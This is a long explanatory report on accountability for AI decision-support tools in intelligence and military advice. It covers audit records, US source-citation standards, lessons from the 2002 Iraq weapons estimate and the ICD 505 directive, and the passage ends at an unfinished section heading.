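# Accountability for AI systems used in national security advice: audit trails, attribution of recommendations, and who answers for errors

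## What AI advice in national security is, and what accountability for it requires

Intelligence agencies, defence ministries and military commands use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and analyse information, draft assessments and recommend options to the people who make decisions. Software that does this is called a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target with no further human input. Accountability for AI advice matters most when things go badly and someone wants to know why the system gave the advice it did, whether anyone could have known better, and who has to answer for it.

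Militaries have had decision-support software since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the early systems as relying on intricate decision trees. Developers now train systems on data instead of writing the rules by hand, and vendors offer language models that draft reports and answer questions in plain English. The division of labour in intelligence work is much older than this software. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a delegation, in which a policymaker who cannot sit in on another government's deliberations relies on an intelligence service to observe and interpret them. AI adds a second delegation, from the analyst to the software.

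### One piece of advice, from collection to decision

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) divides intelligence work into six steps: direction, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. Military staffs add another step when they turn an assessment into a recommendation. An invented case shows where AI enters this process.

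Suppose a militia is advancing on a foreign capital where a government has an embassy of sixty people. In the stage called direction, the foreign minister asks the intelligence service whether the militia could arrive within a month, and asks the defence staff what to do about the embassy. The service then collects phone calls, satellite images, local news and reports from agents, far more than its staff can go through.

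Agencies turned to AI mainly because of the volume of data. A former director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, estimated that going through twenty years of imagery by hand would take 8 million analysts (quoted in Blanchard and Taddeo). The NGA's current director told Congress that its intake of data will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*).

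Processing turns this raw material into something an analyst can use. The CIA's AI projects include language translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes NGA Maven as computer vision that detects and identifies objects in pictures and video. Blanchard and Taddeo report that in an early academic test, a University of Missouri model found missile sites in south-eastern China eighty times faster than human analysts, with the same 90 per cent accuracy. In the invented case, software counts trucks at a militia depot and translates 900 phone calls. In one call, a commander says the column will leave in ten days, but the software translates this as "ten weeks".

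At the analysis step, AI mostly searches and filters data. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the US National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts sift their data, and that its cybersecurity chief expects work that takes days or weeks to go "much faster". Palantir, a US software company, sells MetaConstellation, a platform that merges satellite, radar and social-media data and lets users ask questions in ordinary language. Wood and colleagues caution that much of the press coverage of such products echoes the company's marketing. The embassy analyst asks a similar tool when the militia plans to move. The answer is in ten weeks, with a citation to the translated call.

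AI is also used to write reports. The CIA plans AI "coworkers" that will "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, its deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis added that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. NGA had generated products with AI earlier, and by mid-2025 it had a standard label for those that no human hand had touched, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. In June 2026, the US Marine Corps added an AI tool for operational reporting to its Maven software, according to Terrill's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026).

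*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. In the invented case, the draft reads, "The militia is unlikely to reach the capital within two months." The analyst tidies the wording and passes it on.

The defence staff now has to turn that sentence into a recommendation. The best-known tool for this is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 air campaign against Iran. It merges sensor data into one picture, ranks targets by importance, and proposes which unit should strike and with what munitions (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, that such a system structures the choice before any human is involved.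 In the embassy case, for example, the planning tool ranks three options (keep everyone, send half home, evacuate) and puts keeping everyone first because the assessment allows two months. Moving the staff to a hotel beside the airport is not on the list, and nobody thinks of it. The minister keeps everyone in place, and on the eleventh day the militia arrives and closes the airport road.

People now use tools of this kind on a very large scale, at least in the United States, where most of the public information comes from. The Maven Smart System had over 100,000 users in September 2026, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access again on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

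GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, is bigger still. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel used it and that frontier models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher count from the same week. Neither number separates advice on operations from office paperwork. The public record outside the US is thin. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists a planning tool from the French company Thales and a combat guidance system from the Chinese company StarSee, but both are known mainly as products their makers offer.

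### How a language model answers from documents

The embassy analyst's search tool joins a language model to a document archive, a design that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Beforehand, software cuts the archive into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the analyst types a question, the software converts that too and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *d*:

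cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the two point the same way. The software puts the best few passages, perhaps ten, into the model's input together with the question. The model then writes its answer one word or word-fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given the whole input and the text so far, and the software picks one.

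Anyone who later has to explain an answer needs to know that a passage ranked eleventh had no influence on it, however important the passage was. The model also draws on what it learned in training, so a sentence may not be based on the documents beside it, and the model can generate citations the same way it generates the rest of the text. The same question may get a different answer next week because the archive has grown, the supplier has updated the model, or the random selection came out differently.

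### What accountability means

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. In the first, looser sense, an accountable agency is one that behaves well. This section uses the second, stricter sense, and Bovens gives its standard definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

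The actor is a person or an organisation, which rules out software, because a model can produce text about its output but cannot be removed from a post. The forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, but it must be a specific person or body. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough without consequences. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. That requirement seems right for secret services, because a service that briefs a committee only when it chooses to, and loses nothing by a bad answer, is not accountable to that committee.

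Accountability is often confused with transparency, explainability and legal liability. Transparency means that information is open to view. Bovens treats it as a precondition for accountability, but insufficient by itself because it doesn't guarantee that any particular body will examine the information. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given output. An official can be held accountable for relying on an opaque model, and using an explainable model doesn't ensure that anyone will answer for errors. Legal liability is a duty under law to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, as decided by a court. It is narrower than accountability, since an analyst may lose their job over a careless assessment that broke no law.

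### A record, a link to the grounds, and someone who must answer

Accountability mostly happens after the event. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says it involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given, and being able to impose sanctions. Together with Bovens's definition, this implies three requirements for AI advice. Establishing facts requires a record of what the system received, what it produced and what people did with it. Judging the reasons requires a link from the recommendation to the material it was based on. Finally, a person or body must have to answer questions and face consequences. In the embassy case, each of these requirements fails without the other two.

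Suppose the service has only the record. Investigators get every query, output and mouse click, with exact times, in thousands of entries. They can see that the analyst's tool was given dozens of reports that week, but not which one the judgement about two months came from. Nobody has a duty to explain the record to them either, so the file is shelved.

If only the link is kept, a reviewer can trace the sentence in the assessment to the intercepted call. But the service has since retranslated its archive with a better model, and the translation of the call now reads "ten days", so the analyst appears to have ignored a plain warning. Nobody can show otherwise without a record of the text on the screen in the week of the assessment, and no named official has to resolve the discrepancy.

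If accountability means only that one person is responsible, the head of analysis appears before a parliamentary committee, says that the staff followed procedure, and resigns. Someone has answered for the error, but the committee never learns about the translation, and the software keeps making the same mistake in other people's assessments.

### Why national security makes this harder

Secrecy reduces the number of possible forums, since most people who might ask questions don't know the advice exists. It also limits what outsiders can say about the tools. Blanchard and Taddeo had to work from public sources because agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret.

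Speed is another difficulty. According to Klare, Maven can take in damage reports and produce a fresh target list within minutes, and in the Iran campaign US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people under such time pressure can hardly verify a recommendation independently. Their example is hypothetical and the technical failures they list come from experiments, so their memo doesn't establish how often this goes wrong in the field. But at 340 targets a day, there is little time to check each one unless a great many people share the work.

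Many different parties also build and supply these systems. Palantir makes the Maven platform, and Anthropic's model Claude was added to it in late 2024. By May 2026, Klare writes, the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and others to take over its role. Two recommendations made on the same platform a few months apart may therefore come from different companies' models. Users build tools as well. Staff had made 100,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) on GenAI.mil by the spring of 2026, and technologists working beside the operators at US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps during the Iran war (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Probasco and colleagues had warned in 2024 that people use general-purpose assistants for jobs nobody has tested them for. When the user is also the developer,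 it is much less clear who should have done the testing.

Finally, the outcome often cannot show whether the advice was good. If the minister had evacuated the embassy and the militia had then halted, nobody would know whether it would have come otherwise. Probasco and colleagues illustrate the general point with a fair coin. Even after enough tosses to establish that heads has a probability of one half, nobody can predict the next one. Some of the uncertainty about an enemy's next move is also irreducible. Suppose a service gives a 20 per cent chance of attack in ten unrelated cases, and that figure is exactly right each time. The chance that no attack happens in any of the ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. An inquiry usually has only one outcome to examine, and even ten would be weak evidence of the quality of the judgement.

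An error of advice is a defect that a competent check could have found at the time with the information then available, such as a mistranslated call, an omitted report, or more confidence than the sources supported. This makes it different from a bad outcome. The ten-week figure in the embassy case was an error, and would have been one even if the militia had never left its depot. The advice would have been sound if the translation had been right, the commander had really said ten weeks, the assessment had given a one-in-five chance of an earlier move, and the militia had come early because a rival faction opened the road. The embassy would still have been trapped, but the minister would have knowingly accepted the risk and should be the one to answer questions about it. An investigator can tell these two cases apart only by going back to what the analyst and the staff had in front of them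 that day.

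## How intelligence agencies and military staffs made advice traceable before AI

Long before AI, intelligence services wrote rules for citing sources and recording disagreement, and military staffs developed forms, logs and approval chains to make their advice to commanders traceable. Many of the US intelligence rules took their present form after the mistaken October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

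### The American analytic standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies and sets their rules for written analysis in a directive known as ICD 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for method:

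1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods. In the embassy case, this would include the fact that software had translated the call.
2. Express and explain uncertainty, including what causes it and how much a judgement depends on assumptions.
3. Keep reported information apart from the analyst's own assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong.
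4. Assess plausible alternatives, especially where an unlikely event would do great damage.
5. Be relevant to the customer and address the implications.
6. Argue clearly, with the main message first, and acknowledge significant contrary information.
7. Say whether the judgement has changed since the last product on the subject, and why.
8. Be as accurate as the information allows, and don't dodge hard judgements for fear of being wrong.
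9. Use maps, charts and images where they help.

The directive binds every agency, but nearly all the detail under these headings is phrased as what products "should" do, and agencies adapt it to each product's purpose and deadline. The firm rules are about wording. An analyst must state a likelihood using one of two fixed sets of terms. A "confidence level" describes how good the basis for a judgement is, so an analyst can be highly confident that the odds of something are even. It must not appear in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two.

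Britain has a similar scale, the probability yardstick, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis in the Cabinet Office maintains. The percentages are approximate.

| US terms (ICD 203) | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
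| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale has gaps, so an analyst who estimates a 7 per cent chance has to round up or down. The American bands touch, but some are very wide. The embassy assessment called the militia "unlikely" to arrive within two months. On the American scale, that could mean anything from a one-in-five chance to nearly one in two, and a minister might well evacuate at the upper end but not at the lower.

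### What a source citation must contain

A companion directive, ODNI's ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires the analyst to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. Each endnote gives the originator, an identifier that lets a reader find the document, the title, the date, the page if there is one, and a description of the source's quality. It also gives separate classification markings for the endnote, the extracted information and the whole source document. The analyst should cite the most original usable source, so the embassy assessment should point to the intercepted call rather than a summary of it.

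A report that merely agrees with the judgement fails the test of dependence, although analysts may include it in a separate, optional list of background references. Machine-generated citations often fail this test. Analysts may not use the optional list just to show how widely they searched. The finished product therefore records what the analyst relied on, and an investigator must look elsewhere for what the analyst read and set aside.

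ICD 206 also "strongly encourages", but does not require, a source summary statement, which is a short account of the evidence as a whole. It covers the strengths and weaknesses of the sources, which ones matter most to the key judgements, where they corroborate or contradict each other, and what expertise the analysts brought. This is probably the most useful part for a busy reader, because many endnotes can trace back to the same informant.

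For at least a year, the agency must keep its own record of sources that can change or disappear, such as web pages, phone conversations and chat sessions. If a product has a stated time horizon, the agency keeps the source material until the horizon passes or for five years, whichever is shorter. It keeps the product itself, with its sourcing, on file as a document of record. If the embassy analyst's service had treated its machine translations as a changeable source, it would still have had the words "ten weeks" after the archive was retranslated.

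The rules apply only to product types that agencies have nominated, and agencies can request exemptions. In a crisis, an analyst may send out a product without full sourcing, but the agency must reissue it with the sources within 30 days. Agencies remove all sourcing from versions for the public. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial data, which extends to AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. A separate directive, ICD 505, deals with AI itself.

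Neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 requires the analyst or the approving manager to sign the product, so a reader can trace a sentence to its source more easily than to the person who wrote it. The head of each agency has to ensure that its products meet the standards.

### Coordination, dissent and the ombudsman

The most formal American product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint view of all the agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the agencies produced one at the time. Someone in the executive branch, Congress or the military requested it, and staff wrote terms of reference that set out the questions. A senior specialist called a national intelligence officer managed the draft and sent it to the agencies, whose experts commented and then met to argue over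 the text. Anyone who failed to persuade the others could write a dissenting footnote. The draft usually then went to other experts inside and outside government, and finally to a board of agency heads for approval.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the body responsible for estimates from 1952 to 1967, explained that the estimate belonged to the director of central intelligence. The agency heads couldn't outvote the director but could dissent even if the director objected. This arrangement was rather good for accountability, because readers could tell who owned the text and which agency disagreed.

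Ordinary products get much less scrutiny. The committee found that the manager who approves a product often hasn't read the raw reports behind it, and that a senior analyst's work is usually edited but not reviewed for substance. One analyst's opinion could reach the president without any other expert checking it.

An analyst who believes that an intelligence product is distorted can go to an ombudsman, a post the CIA created in 1992. In June 2002, the CIA published a paper on links between Iraq and al-Qaida, drafted by its counterterrorism centre, even though the regional office disagreed with the paper's approach. The CIA included a note on the differences, but the regional office thought the note was inadequate. Four days later, the ombudsman received a confidential complaint that the paper misled readers because it didn't make clear that the regional analysts had not agreed to it.

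Today every agency must designate someone to hear such complaints. Analysts outside ODNI start in their own agency. If that fails or would expose them, they can go to the ODNI ombudsman, who can open an inquiry. The original 2015 text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* gave the ombudsman's job to the official who ran the analytic standards group, who might therefore have had to hear complaints about their own work. A 2022 amendment barred the ombudsman from holding any other ODNI post. The proceedings are confidential, except for serious misconduct or breaches of law or ethics. Confidentiality protects the analyst, but it also means few outsiders will learn of the dispute.

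British practice puts more weight on agreement. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), made up of senior officials from the agencies and the main departments, issues assessments that Cabinet Office staff draft and departmental experts discuss. It normally agrees on a single text without dissenting footnotes. Ministers get a clear answer, but they can't tell from the text whether a specialist objected, and the objection is recorded only if the specialist writes it down elsewhere.

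### Staff work in a military headquarters

Military staffs describe a situation, as intelligence assessments do, and also recommend what to do about it. In an American headquarters, each staff section (intelligence, operations, logistics and so on) keeps a staff estimate, a running record of the facts in its field, its assumptions and whether it can support the options under discussion. British Army officers use a similar "combat estimate" based on seven set questions.

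The US Army's traditional form for a written recommendation is the staff study. If the defence staff had used one for the embassy, the author would have listed the facts, the assumptions (including "We will have two months' warning"), the options, the criteria for comparing them and a recommendation. The author would then have sent the study to the other sections, and each would have marked it "concur" or "nonconcur". A logistics officer who knew that only one road led to the airport could have refused to concur and attached reasons, which the author would have had to answer in writing. The commander would then have received the whole exchange and signed to approve or disapprove the recommendation.

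Little of this is strictly compulsory. American joint doctrine is authoritative, but a commander may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. Commanders also often decide after an oral briefing with slides, and the main record of the decision is then the order that follows. An order includes the chosen course of action and who issued it, but seldom the rejected options or the names of officers who objected.

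The operations centre keeps a log. The US Army's standard form has columns for the time, the incident or message, the action taken and the initials of the person making the entry. An officer running a command investigation usually wants the log early, because it shows when a warning reached the headquarters and who dealt with it. The log is a poor guide to anyone's reasoning, because the watch officer records that a report came in at 03:40 and went to the intelligence section, but not why the section didn't believe it.

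### How a target gets approved

Targeting has the most elaborate approval process of any military advice. Say the staff want to strike the militia's truck depot. In American practice, the steps are roughly these:

- **Development.** Analysts establish what the site is, exactly where it is, what it does for the militia and what damaging it would achieve. They put the evidence in an electronic target folder.
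- **Vetting.** Intelligence agencies outside the command check whether the evidence is accurate. Is this building really the depot?
- **Validation.** The command checks that striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Staff also compare it with the no-strike list, which covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected sites.
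- **Damage estimate and legal review.** Specialists estimate the harm to civilians by a set method, and a military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful.
- **Decision.** A commander with the authority for that level of risk approves the strike or refuses it.

The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement apply to every strike. Pentagon policy requires commands to have legal advisers available, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the same of its parties. The lawyer only advises, and the commander remains responsible. Outside vetting is standard for targets planned in advance. When a target appears suddenly, the staff may have only minutes to identify it and judge the strike's legality without outside vetting.

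Several signatures add little protection if everyone relies on the same faulty database. In May 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it was a Yugoslav arms procurement office. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that summer that his agency had used an unsuitable map technique to locate the building, that military and intelligence databases didn't show the embassy at its current address, and that no later review caught either mistake. The reviewers had relied on those databases too. The CIA eventually dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, which it could do because the target's paper trail led back to the people who nominated it.

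### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise war, several senators asked for an estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies had never produced one devoted to that subject, and a typical estimate took three to six months. The national intelligence officer in charge had official guidance by 12 September, sent out a draft on the 23rd, held one all-day meeting on the 25th and circulated a second draft on the 26th. The estimate did not go through the usual review by peers and outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced it told the Senate committee that outsiders would have been an "amen chorus". The board approved the estimate on 1 October.

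The Senate committee concluded that most of the major key judgements either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. The clearest example was "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The reports showed that Iraq could make such weapons, was buying materials with both civilian and military uses, and had never fully accounted for its old stocks. An analyst could reasonably infer from this that Iraq might still have weapons, but could not state as fact that it did. CIA analysts later told the committee that "we judge" or "we assess" would have been more accurate.

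Several claims had thinner sourcing than a reader would have guessed. Most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons plants came from one human source, known as Curveball, and American agencies never had direct access to him. A report that Niger planned to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium ore concentrate came from a foreign government's intelligence service.

The claim that Iraq had renewed production of chemical weapons rested largely on a judgement that it might have been moving such weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgement depended largely on the idea that a certain kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological activity. The committee called this "layering", meaning that each assessment was built on the previous one without carrying over its doubts. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the truck means weapons activity, the same chance that such activity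 means weapons are being moved, and the same chance that moving weapons means new production, then the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. On the ICD 203 scale, the whole chain is therefore "unlikely" even though each link is "likely". Other evidence could raise the figure, but an analyst would have to show it.

The estimate did record dissent, but much more visibly in some places than in others. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the text that the White House released in July 2003. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had been trying to buy were parts for uranium centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they probably weren't, and its view appears in brackets after the majority's. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought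 the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets and found no compelling case for a revived nuclear weapons programme. The bureau has its own statement at the end of the key judgements. The Air Force's intelligence chief objected in a bullet point to the claim that Iraq's drones were mainly for delivering chemical or biological agents.

The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes reported on page 24 that Iraq was trying to get uranium from Africa. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered the African claims "highly dubious", but its opinion appeared on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes. One of the bureau's analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that many readers never get past the key judgements.

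A missing footnote didn't always mean agreement either. Another analyst from the bureau also disagreed with the drone judgement, but the bureau did not join the Air Force's dissent, so an investigator with only the printed estimate would have thought the bureau agreed. The analyst said this was probably because of the speed of the process.

The CIA gave the public still less in an unclassified white paper issued in October 2002. The estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), dropped "We judge" and stated the claim as fact. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* summarises the Senate committee's finding that the repeated removal of qualifications and dissents gave the public an inaccurate picture. The white paper mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes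 were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the Energy Department's specialists. According to Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, before anyone had asked for the estimate it supposedly summarised.

### What the inquiries could reconstruct

The Senate committee's staff could establish all this because the agencies had kept the reports. They received about 15,000 pages in June 2003 and over 30,000 more in answer to later requests, interviewed more than 200 people, and compared each judgement with the intelligence behind it. They also tried to ignore what had been found in Iraq since the invasion and to judge the analysts on what was available at the time. The committee observed that a judgement can turn out completely right or completely wrong regardless of how careful the analysis was.

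The first delivery contained assessments and the reporting behind them. The staff did not ask for intelligence that contradicted the estimate until late October, and it arrived a month later. A file compiled to show the grounds for a judgement will naturally leave out most of the grounds against it.

The White House refused to give the committee the relevant President's Daily Briefs, the short intelligence summaries written for the president, so the committee couldn't fully determine whether the judgements had reached policymakers properly. It also learned only in June 2004, a month before it finished, that in September 2001 the CIA had written a paper on Iraq and the 11 September attacks. The public had even less to go on, because when the CIA answered a freedom of information request that same June, only 14 of the estimate's 93 pages contained any text (National Security Archive, 2004).

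A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one source on mobile weapons laboratories was a fabricator. Nobody withdrew or corrected the source's original report, and it went into the October estimate. The warning and the report were both on file, but nothing connected them, a failure that matters for any system of citations.

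Lord Butler's 2004 review compared the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) with the dossier the British government published in September 2002, and found that the dossier had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The dossier also didn't explain that its best-known claim, that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, probably referred to battlefield munitions. Brian Jones, who led the Defence Intelligence Staff's specialists on chemical and biological weapons, had put his reservations in writing a few days before publication, so there was evidence that a qualified person had objected at the time. His superiors relied on a new report that his team wasn't allowed to see, and MI6 withdrew that report in 2003. Butler also criticised the informality of Tony Blair's government, in which ministers discussed much of the policy without papers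 circulated beforehand. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry found in 2016 that the JIC should have told Blair that the intelligence hadn't established its case beyond doubt.

These inquiries could question witnesses and pass judgement but had no power to discipline anyone. Butler regarded the failings as collective and hoped that John Scarlett, who had chaired the JIC, would still become head of MI6, which he did.

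### What changed, and whether the standards work

Congress passed an intelligence reform act in December 2004 that created ODNI and required someone to check that analysis was objective and properly sourced. According to National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate and the 11 September attacks prompted this requirement, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis after the Butler review.

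The rules have been applied unevenly. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. All four had an ombudsman, but only as a side duty. New analysts had gone without training in the standards during the pandemic. For three years, Cyber Command had held no board to evaluate its products, and no rule required it to, because combatant commands are not formally part of the intelligence community. Pentagon policy applies the standards to these commands but does not require them to check compliance. Intelligence for military operations is therefore subject to weaker checks than intelligence for the White House. Congress made annual training in the standards compulsory for the intelligence agencies in December 2022, some months before the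 evaluation came out.

Critics complain that such standards turn into box-ticking. The Australian reasoning specialist Tim van Gelder (2019) found many problems with the scale that ODNI uses to grade products, and questioned its efficiency and its treatment of expertise. The Iraq estimate lends the complaint some support. It included confidence levels, named dissents and an admission that "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes, so a hurried grader could have marked it as meeting many of the standards, even though it gave "high confidence" to the claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

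Defenders of the standards can reply that graders using the nine headings must check more than whether a caveat is present. They must also check whether the reports support the judgement and whether anyone tested an alternative. Senate staff asked much the same questions about the estimate in 2003, and it failed on documents that the agencies already had in 2002. The committee also found that analysts had used none of the formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocacy. The defenders seem right to the extent that graders open the sources, which takes time and access. The Inspector General checked whether boards met and analysts had training, so the evaluation can't show whether the standards improve judgements.

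Recording dissent also depends on people feeling safe to dissent. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers to keep quiet. This is an opinion piece, but *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter who describe slower and sometimes suspended sharing with Congress and between agencies. The last column of the table below gives the formal position, which may therefore differ from current practice.

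| Practice | What it records | Who signs | Who can ask to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US analytic product | Judgements, likelihoods and the sources they depend on | No signature required; the agency head answers for compliance | Cleared readers, ODNI evaluators, congressional intelligence committees |
| National Intelligence Estimate | The agreed text and each agency's dissent | Issued in the name of the director (since 2005, of national intelligence) | Cleared officials, congressional intelligence committees, official inquiries |
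| Ombudsman's file | An analyst's complaint and how it was handled | The ombudsman handles it in confidence | Almost nobody, except in cases of serious misconduct or where the law requires it |
| JIC assessment | One agreed text, normally without dissents | The committee as a body | Ministers, public inquiries, and Parliament's intelligence committee unless ministers refuse |
| Staff study | Facts, assumptions, options and objections | The author, each section consulted, and the commander | Higher headquarters, inspectors general, investigating officers |
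| Operations log | Times, messages and actions taken | The person making each entry, by initials | Higher headquarters, inspectors general, investigating officers |
| Commander's order | The chosen course of action, rarely the rejected ones | The commander, or a staff officer on the commander's behalf | Subordinate units, higher headquarters, investigating officers |
| Target folder and approval | Evidence, vetting, damage estimate and decision | The approving commander; the lawyer only advises | Higher headquarters, inspectors general, investigating officers |

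## The rules that require records and name responsible officials

ICD 203, ICD 206 and the military's staff procedures apply to an assessment or recommendation whether a person or a program drafted it. Since about 2020, governments have also written rules specifically for AI systems. Most of these set firmer requirements for who is responsible than for what must be recorded, and the strictest logging rule exempts national security altogether.

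### What ICD 505 requires

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets the US intelligence agencies' rules for AI. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025. It covers AI that the agencies develop, buy or use, and AI that others run on their behalf. Every agency must name a chief AI officer, and the director must name one for the whole intelligence community. The community-wide officer is the "accountable official" for putting the directive into practice.

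The directive requires an agency's AI, including the hardware, software and data, to be "auditable for performance and compliance with relevant guidance". The agency must audit it periodically, and its own staff must be able to review and verify the results. The directive doesn't specify how often to audit, what a system must record or how long the agency must keep the records. An agency could probably comply by testing its translation software once a year on a thousand sample calls and filing the error rate. That test might show that the software confuses days with weeks, but it wouldn't show what was on the embassy analyst's screen.

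The traceability clause comes closer to what an investigator needs. It requires agencies to maintain "data traceability" between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". In the embassy case, that would mean a trail from the recorded call to its translation, the passage the search tool retrieved, and the answer "ten weeks". The agency decides how much of this is practicable. It can easily store the passages the software gave the model, but establishing which of them influenced the answer is much harder. Where relevant, agencies must also design and deploy AI so that analysts can meet ICD 203 and ICD 206. An analyst who can't trace an AI summary back to the original report therefore has good grounds to complain about the tool.

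Agencies must track the provenance of their AI throughout its life and enter every model in a central registry. Staff across the intelligence community can search the registry, but especially sensitive entries may go into separate registries. The community's chief AI officer decides what an entry contains. The registry lists models but doesn't record each use of them, so an investigator might learn which translation model an agency had in March, but not who relied on it. The community's chief data officer must set minimum standards for documenting training data, at least where developers have filled gaps in the data, altered it or generated it artificially.

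Personnel remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. They must be able to review, challenge and reject what a system recommends. The clause doesn't specify which person is accountable, and several people contributed to the embassy error. The analyst trusted the translation, a manager approved the assessment, and somebody else accepted the software for use on intercepted calls. ICD 505 leaves that decision to each agency, which must have a process for "identifying accountability" when AI output is unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased. The agency must also give users a way to report such output and must respond to their reports.

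Under the directive, anyone who receives data that AI "produced or substantially influenced" should be told, for example by a watermark. An agency may leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods. The directive doesn't define "substantially". A machine translation clearly qualifies, but an assessment that an analyst drafted with AI and then rewrote might not. In that case, the defence staff would get no notice that the two-month judgement came from a machine.

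Another clause requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice if it expects a system change that could seriously harm another agency's work. An upgrade that improves translations wouldn't trigger this duty, even though such an upgrade made the embassy analyst look negligent.

### Exemptions and waivers

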